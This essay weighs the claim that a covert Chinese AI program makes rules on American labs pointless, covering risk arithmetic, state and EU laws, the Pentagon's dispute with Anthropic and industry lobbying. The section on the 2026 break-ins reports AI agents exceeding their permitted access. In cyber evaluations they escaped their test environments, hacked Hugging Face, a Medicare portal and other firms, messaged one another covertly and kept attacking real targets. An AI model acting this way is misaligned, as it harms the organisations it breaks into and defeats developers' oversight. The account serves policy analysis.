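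If the domestic risk is *d* and the foreign risk is *f*, removing the domestic risk lowers the total risk by *d*(1 − *f*), so the benefit shrinks as the foreign risk grows.

| Foreign risk | Total with a 10% domestic risk | Total with no domestic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, rules on labs reduce the total risk unless a foreign disaster is certain. Real rules don't remove the domestic risk completely, but a rule that halved it would cut the total from 19% to 14.5%.

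The calculation assumes that the rule does not change the foreign risk. If American restraint led Beijing to race harder and take more chances, the foreign risk would rise, but it would have to rise from 10% to about 14.7% to cancel the benefit of halving the domestic risk. A long American halt might conceivably cause such a rise, but a requirement to report accidents seems very unlikely to.

The assumption that the two risks are independent is more doubtful. If both countries build AI with the same methods, their systems may fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, the foreign program has a disaster exactly when the domestic one would. The total risk is then only 10%, and removing the domestic risk doesn't lower it. The secret-program argument is strongest here, and copying makes it more relevant, because a lab that copies American models may also copy their faults. Some fixes could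 spread the same way. A Chinese model trained on the outputs of a safer American one might be somewhat safer itself, though this can't be relied on.

The harms from smaller accidents add up rather than overlapping like this. If American AI systems caused ten break-ins a year, a rule that prevented those break-ins would reduce the total by ten, however many foreign systems caused.

### The break-ins of 2026

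In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had never meant to release the model mainly responsible. By OpenAI's account, the agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves) were looking for answers to the test problems. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging system. Most of the agents already had the answers but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade the test.

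Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It published a disclosure on July 16 and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days later.

The first signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier, on May 12, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages on a message board. In late May, an internal team saw some of these messages and found that the agents had internet access they weren't supposed to have. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests after some repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning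 signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

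The models took login credentials from one organisation and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. In the remaining case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

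Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models' own aims or behaviour would be at fault. But Anthropic is judging its own product, and in one case the model kept attacking after identifying the target as real. The company said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

The Australian case became public last, although it happened before the Hugging Face break-in. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent without the safeguards usual in public models. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. It told Services Australia, the agency in charge, on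 September 10 by emailing an inbox for public tips. The agency's staff read the email the next day, and word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the notification.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough", and he agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

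There are no reports of physical injury in these cases, and the known losses were modest: some private data, some credentials and a lot of staff time. An opponent of regulation can fairly say that the United States shouldn't give up months of its lead to prevent accidents of this size. But OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", and the precautions that might have helped would not have taken months.

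Anthropic says it could have checked before its tests whether the machines could reach the internet, and watched the logs while the tests were running. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. A government review before release, like the one in Trump's abandoned executive order, would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI wasn't going to release it.

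### What the enacted laws require

All these break-ins happened while California's SB 53 was in force. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. They must also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted.

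The duty to write a framework comes closest to addressing what went wrong. The statute requires the framework to cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but the company writes the framework itself. The law also deals only with catastrophic risk, and the break-ins fell far below that threshold, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

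The reporting duty has a similar gap. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but the Medicare breach and the Anthropic incidents probably would not.

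New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely resembles California's law but requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

With a legal deadline counted from August 12, Services Australia would have heard about the breach two weeks sooner under a 15-day limit and nearly four weeks sooner under a 72-hour limit. That assumes the law covers smaller breaches and requires labs to notify the victim, whereas reports under SB 53 go to the state of California. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty.

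Neither deadline would have prevented the Medicare breach or shortened the nearly eight weeks that passed before OpenAI recorded it. Both deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, so a reporting duty does little if the company isn't looking for incidents. But reports can prevent later accidents. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and found break-ins it had missed since April. A law would make such warnings depend less on a company's goodwill.

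The European Union's AI Act requires more in some respects. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy, though the copyright policy is unrelated to the risks discussed here. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group.

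These duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. They may not cover a purely internal model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

| Duty | Law | Risk it mainly addresses | Bearing on the 2026 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control | Covers internal use, but the company sets its own standard |
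| Incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU AI Act | Repeated accidents, slow repairs | Could have sped up the Medicare response if the duty had covered it |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53 | Dangers that managers ignore or hide | Might have helped in May, if the staff who saw the signs had understood them |
| Tests of the model | EU AI Act | Criminal misuse, loss of control | Most of the break-ins happened during tests |
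| Security for the model | EU AI Act, partly SB 53 | Theft by criminals or a rival state | Little |
| Information for companies that build on the model | EU AI Act | Harm to users | None |

The entry on tests is awkward for supporters of regulation. Anthropic's three break-ins and the one at Hugging Face all happened while the companies were measuring how well their models could hack, which is the kind of test that lab rules encourage. Both companies had removed some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. A law that demanded more tests without setting standards for where to run them could cause more such accidents.

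Australia has proposed rules that would come closer to the problem. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, quickly disclose rogue behaviour, and maintain security controls at every stage of development and after release. The security controls would therefore cover internal tests. Albanese told reporters that the government's review had recommended mandatory reporting, but the review recommended only that the government "consider" it, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce its bill in 2027.

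Harm to ordinary users is mostly a matter for other laws. ZwillGen mentions that some states are considering separate bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment. Those bills don't depend on what China does either.

### What these laws leave out

The secret-program argument is right that none of these laws binds a foreign state. California can't send an inspector to a Chinese military data centre. EU rules apply to a Chinese company if it offers its models in Europe, but not to the Chinese army.

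Many of the laws also exempt national security work at home. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

The word "exclusively" narrows the EU exemption. A company that sells a model to both the public and an army still has to meet the duties for the public model, but a model that a defence ministry built for itself and never sold would be exempt.

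American rules are looser. Congress has not imposed comparable duties on frontier labs, and a state has very little power to regulate federal agencies. SB 53 doesn't try to, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". The White House's April 2025 guidance on federal agencies' use of AI excluded national security systems. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly on AI had become a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief.

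Someone worried mainly about an accident inside an American or Chinese military AI program will find little reassurance in the enacted laws. Those laws can affect the American military only indirectly, through the companies that supply it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy models from the labs. If a law leads a company to test a model more carefully or guard it better against theft, an army that buys the model benefits even though the law doesn't apply to the army. The model may also retain any safeguards the company trained into it, whether or not the army wants them.

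The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over safeguards the Pentagon did not want. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth $200 million. The Pentagon wanted its Claude models available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to bar its products from defence contracts. According to The Cipher Brief, the government had never used that power against an American company.

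Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding one designation invalid and also unconstitutional because the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

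The courts could reach different results partly because they applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case is about the risk that an "adversary" compromises a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

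The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticizes the ruling, says Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

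The judges also concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Pentagon even if the company could not change the model after delivery. A rule on labs can therefore affect government work, because the effects of training remain in the model after a customer receives it. That also gives a government a reason to resist such a rule.

Seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice, asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a promise to build its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. The administration told the court on November 18 that the case raised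 no legal questions of broad significance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's limits were one company's terms, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier. If a law imposed the same testing and security duties on every American lab, the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers. Congress could still exempt military versions of a model, and a state that tried to restrict how the federal government uses AI would probably lose in court.

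Duties to test a model or protect it from theft are therefore likely to carry over into military use better than limits on what the Pentagon may do with it. Such limits invite the kind of fight Anthropic had with the Pentagon, whereas testing and security duties leave it free to use the model as it likes. Generals also have their own reasons to want a model that works and that China hasn't copied.

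## Does the argument serve industry lobbying, and does that count against it?

American technology companies and their investors have paid for many of the warnings that regulating AI would help China. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a code below linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI also supplied the military, with a $249 million Pentagon deal from 2022, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in the AI policy publication Transformer.

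### What the companies said

The table quotes some of this material as it appears in three critical accounts: one by Transformer, Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | Aim | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding | Transformer |
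| 2023 | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" | Less AI safety regulation | Transformer |
| 2024 | A website paid for by Andreessen's firm | California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill | Transformer |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, to the White House | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state AI laws, among much else | Abiri |
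| March 2025 | Google, to the White House | In a global competition, "policy decisions will determine the outcome" | A federal law overriding state rules on frontier models | Abiri |
| 2025 | Advertisements for the moratorium on state AI laws | "we can't let China get the upper hand" | Passage of the moratorium | Arbel and Tokson |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | America must "protect America's competitive edge" | Fewer state AI laws | Transformer |

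Only Altman's pitch concerned a hidden program. He wanted government money for OpenAI, not freedom from rules, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so OpenAI's use of that date need not have come from inside information.

Nobody in the table makes the full secret-program argument. The examples are not a fair sample, because the critics chose them, but the critics had good reason to quote more claims about hidden Chinese programs if they found any. Advertisers probably gain little by mentioning a hidden rival, because voters have already heard of DeepSeek.

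Companies can also cite open competition with China in support of almost any request, and they have used it both to resist oversight and to ask for it. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Anthropic's submission, which Abiri also quotes, supported American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system, citing China's progress as a reason for the government to know more.

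### What they spent

Federal lobbying reports show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not what its lobbyists said. Advertisements reveal more about the arguments used. Meta had put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project by about the end of 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. The group's advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

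In August 2025 the industry's supporters started Leading the Future, a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It raised more than $125 million that year, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

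Federal election records link the group to advertisements, text messages and mailings in 36 House and Senate races, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation. The network spent $27.38 million on primaries, including $8 million against Bores, who lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* attributes both totals to TechCrunch.

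The network did worse in November, when most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, though it had put most of its money behind likely winners. Brockman had already backed out of giving a further $25 million in September. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* credits the first finding to WIRED and the second to *The New York Times*.

Industry money also went to the other side. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. It sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

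None of these totals measures spending on the China argument. The two networks disagreed mainly about whether Congress should pass a single set of rules that overrides state laws, and their donors had many reasons to care about that. The records show that companies had a large stake in the outcome, but not which arguments persuaded anyone.

### What the critics get right

Critics say that companies use the threat from China to fend off rules, and most add that the threat is exaggerated or false. There is much better evidence that companies use the threat this way than that it is exaggerated or false.

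In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, described how the "AI race" was used to resist regulation. In its best example, a trade association warned about antitrust bills in 2021, and twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve, whom a reader of the letter would have taken for independent experts, had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

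AI Now's cases mostly concern antitrust and privacy. In notes for a 2018 hearing, Mark Zuckerberg planned to say that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". That claim, true or not, has little to do with whether a lab should test a model for dangerous abilities.

Transformer continues the history into frontier AI and reports that the China threat has been used to support opposing policies on chip exports. Under President Biden, the people who pressed the threat hardest often worried about AI risk as well, and they wanted to restrict exports. Some worked at institutions funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Under Trump, officials with close ties to technology investors used the same threat to argue for deregulation and for selling American chips widely. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, is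 its main funder.

The article's evidence that the threat is exaggerated is that China's most comprehensive AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute. The omission is weak evidence about secret programs, since a government would leave them out of its published plans. The lack of centralised compute is better evidence, since the state could hardly take that many scarce chips unnoticed.

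Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that there is no race to win, because AI development has no finish line and what the leader learns soon reaches everyone else. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. The release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. A leader that moves faster can therefore speed up its followers too.

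They concede that an American lead has some value and that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. Their argument works well against anyone who thinks the United States must stay ahead at any cost, but less well against someone who fears what a rival could do with even a few months' lead in hacking. They expect diminishing returns to limit the leader's advantage if AI began improving itself, but nobody knows yet whether that would happen.

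Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He tests three assumptions behind it:

1. A lead gained through deregulation lasts.
2. Rules slow innovation substantially.
3. The extra speed makes the country safer.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a small difference in scores can take a long time to close, and Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. A short lead also supports both sides. If leads last only months, gaining one isn't worth giving up safety, but a rule that causes a delay of several months could put the rival ahead.

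Abiri disputes the second assumption by pointing to environmental rules, which he says created Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. Emission limits can reward a carmaker for inventing a better engine, and a testing requirement might similarly reward a lab for making a more reliable model. It's harder to see how a cap on compute would reward labs in that way, though it might push them towards more efficient methods.

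Abiri's answer to the third assumption is the most relevant to the secret-program argument. He thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier and, later, lead countries to deploy AI systems they can't control. Those dangers would exist even if China had a secret program, so a person can accept this answer while doubting his other two.

The critics are also less independent of one another than they look. Transformer based its article on a paper by four people, including Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Abiri cites an earlier paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Responsible Statecraft interviewed Hashim for its article.

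### Why a useful claim can still be true

Abiri says the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it "serves powerful interests", but he also gives reasons to think it is wrong. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* relies more on the industry's motive. It calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" and cites polls showing that AI is unpopular. The polls help explain why the industry would want to invoke a foreign threat, but they aren't evidence about whether the threat exists.

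A made-up example shows what a speaker's interest does to the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a large covert program. An independent analyst would report such a program 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. After hearing the analyst report one, the listener should raise the estimate to

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

If a company trying to avoid regulation would make the same claim 80% of the time whether or not the program existed, the calculation becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%, which is where the listener started. A claim from a company with this motive therefore gives the listener no reason to think the program more or less likely than before.

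When someone who would benefit from a claim offers no evidence for it, that can count slightly against the claim. AI companies would gain a great deal from proof of a covert Chinese program, and they employ people who know what a large training run requires. If they had found good evidence, they would probably have mentioned it in their advertisements. But they don't have spy satellites, and an intelligence agency with such evidence might not share it or let them publish it.

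The Cold War cases fit this pattern. The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles built to match the Soviet Union's, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and those estimates were wrong. Western governments had strong reasons to embarrass Moscow, but they correctly suspected it of making biological weapons.

People can also acquire a financial interest in an argument because they believe it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if others act on his argument, but someone who sincerely believed it would have made much the same investments.

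### Believers with nothing to sell

Some people who take competition with China seriously have no obvious financial reason for it. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress China was running several AI races at once, and that the US government should respond with export controls, support for data centres and open-source models. None of those measures requires dropping safety tests for frontier labs.

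Officials need more checking because some have had ties to AI companies or their investors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, Transformer reports. Two other senior White House technology officials had worked for Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Andreessen Horowitz's founders each gave $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. These ties don't show that the officials are insincere, since people who already shared the investors' views were more likely to take such jobs.

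The worry about a Chinese lead in AI doesn't come only from industry, and people who share it don't always oppose rules for AI labs. Biden's officials feared a Chinese lead so much that they restricted sales by some of America's most valuable companies, yet they also required AI companies to report on safety. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, opposed a moratorium on new data centres as "China First", but he thought the country could have "appropriate guardrails" without losing to China.

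### Companies that disagree

AI companies disagree about what follows from the China argument, which suggests that it isn't simply a tool of the industry. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that need them.

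Among OpenAI's leaders, Brockman helped pay for the campaign against candidates who wanted more rules, while Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

Support for regulation might also be self-interested, as Bessent suggested when he warned of regulatory capture, because leading labs can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. The details of a rule can show whether it favours big companies. But if opposing a rule and supporting it both count as proof of greed, greed can't explain why a company chose one over the other.

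People can also hold to the argument for reasons other than greed. Qian thinks it owes more to anxiety about losing to China than to what Chinese models can do. She uses the phrase "but China" bundle for the usual claims about China's talent, electricity, data and success in putting AI to use. She says people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, these people ask whether the tests missed something, or whether China has a secret advantage that will soon speed it up.

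That last question leads people from worrying about open competition to the secret-program argument. Someone anxious about China can make that move without a lobbyist's prompting, and better test results won't reassure them. Qian's evidence comes partly from her own conversations in Washington, so it can't establish how common this reasoning is. Anxious people are sometimes right, so she also examines the claims one by one.

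Lobbying and anxiety about China probably reinforce each other. Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who favour regulating AI start saying that American companies need to succeed. He couldn't get that reaction from people who weren't already worried. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works".

### The same accusation in reverse

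People who want to slow AI down also face questions about their motives. Trump called their efforts a "SICK conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chinese critics treated Amodei's essay as an attack on their country. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

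The accusation has some basis. Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to preserve the American lead, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute didn't allege bad faith, but asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. But we can't tell from Amodei's commercial interest whether AI agents will soon be able to take over much of the internet, as he fears. China's own security chief has called for faster work on preventing AI risks.

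This kind of suspicion makes it harder to judge a warning on its merits. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that Chinese readers mostly sympathised, and that the Chinese researchers closest to their American counterparts were starting to see only anti-Chinese ideology in them. Researchers who believe that have little reason to listen when an American lab reports a real danger.

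The American dispute over data centres has produced similar charges. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blames that campaign on Chinese and Russian state media, a network of non-profit groups funded by an American businessman living in Shanghai, and foreign billionaires. The institute has spent two years campaigning for more American computing infrastructure.

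Some of the institute's evidence is public and easy to check, but it often shows less than the institute claims. For instance, twelve groups opposing data centres received more than $39 million from foreign donors, but most of those donors were Swiss, British or Danish. The institute also finds it suspicious that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter asking for one, but it is fairly ordinary for a successful letter to lead to a bill.

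OpenAI has provided better evidence of a Chinese role. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts that were making posts and images against American data centres, and that it thinks a Chinese company working for provincial governments ran them. OpenAI has an interest in this finding because it needs data centres, but it could also see what the accounts were doing.

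Finding covert accounts doesn't show that they changed many minds. Support for new data centres in Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world, fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026, but residents may have turned against them because of their own electricity bills. The China scholar Samm Sacks told Capelouto that Chinese state media was probably taking advantage of existing opposition. Capelouto also cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a threat. When either side pays for messages, checking electricity prices is more useful than counting posts.

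### What to ask an interested speaker

A company's interest in avoiding rules justifies asking it for evidence that other people can check. If it says a hidden program exists, it should be able to say roughly how many chips the program would need and where they might have come from. If it says a rule would let China take the lead, it should say how many months of delay the rule would cause and how it reached that figure. Supporters of the rule should have to explain which harms it would prevent and how.

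Some evidence about foreign programs has to stay secret. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can examine it in private and ask how confident the analysts are. This check is imperfect, but it would make it harder for officials to present a guess as a finding, as they did before the Iraq war. Independent experts can also be asked to disclose who pays them, which would have changed how people read the 2021 letter on antitrust.

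It also helps to ask what would change the speaker's mind. The claim is testable if the speaker would doubt the program on learning, for example, that China's known data centres accounted for nearly all its chips, or that defectors with the right access had never heard of it. But a speaker who treats every unsuccessful search as proof of good hiding could keep making the claim, and benefiting from it, even if no program existed.
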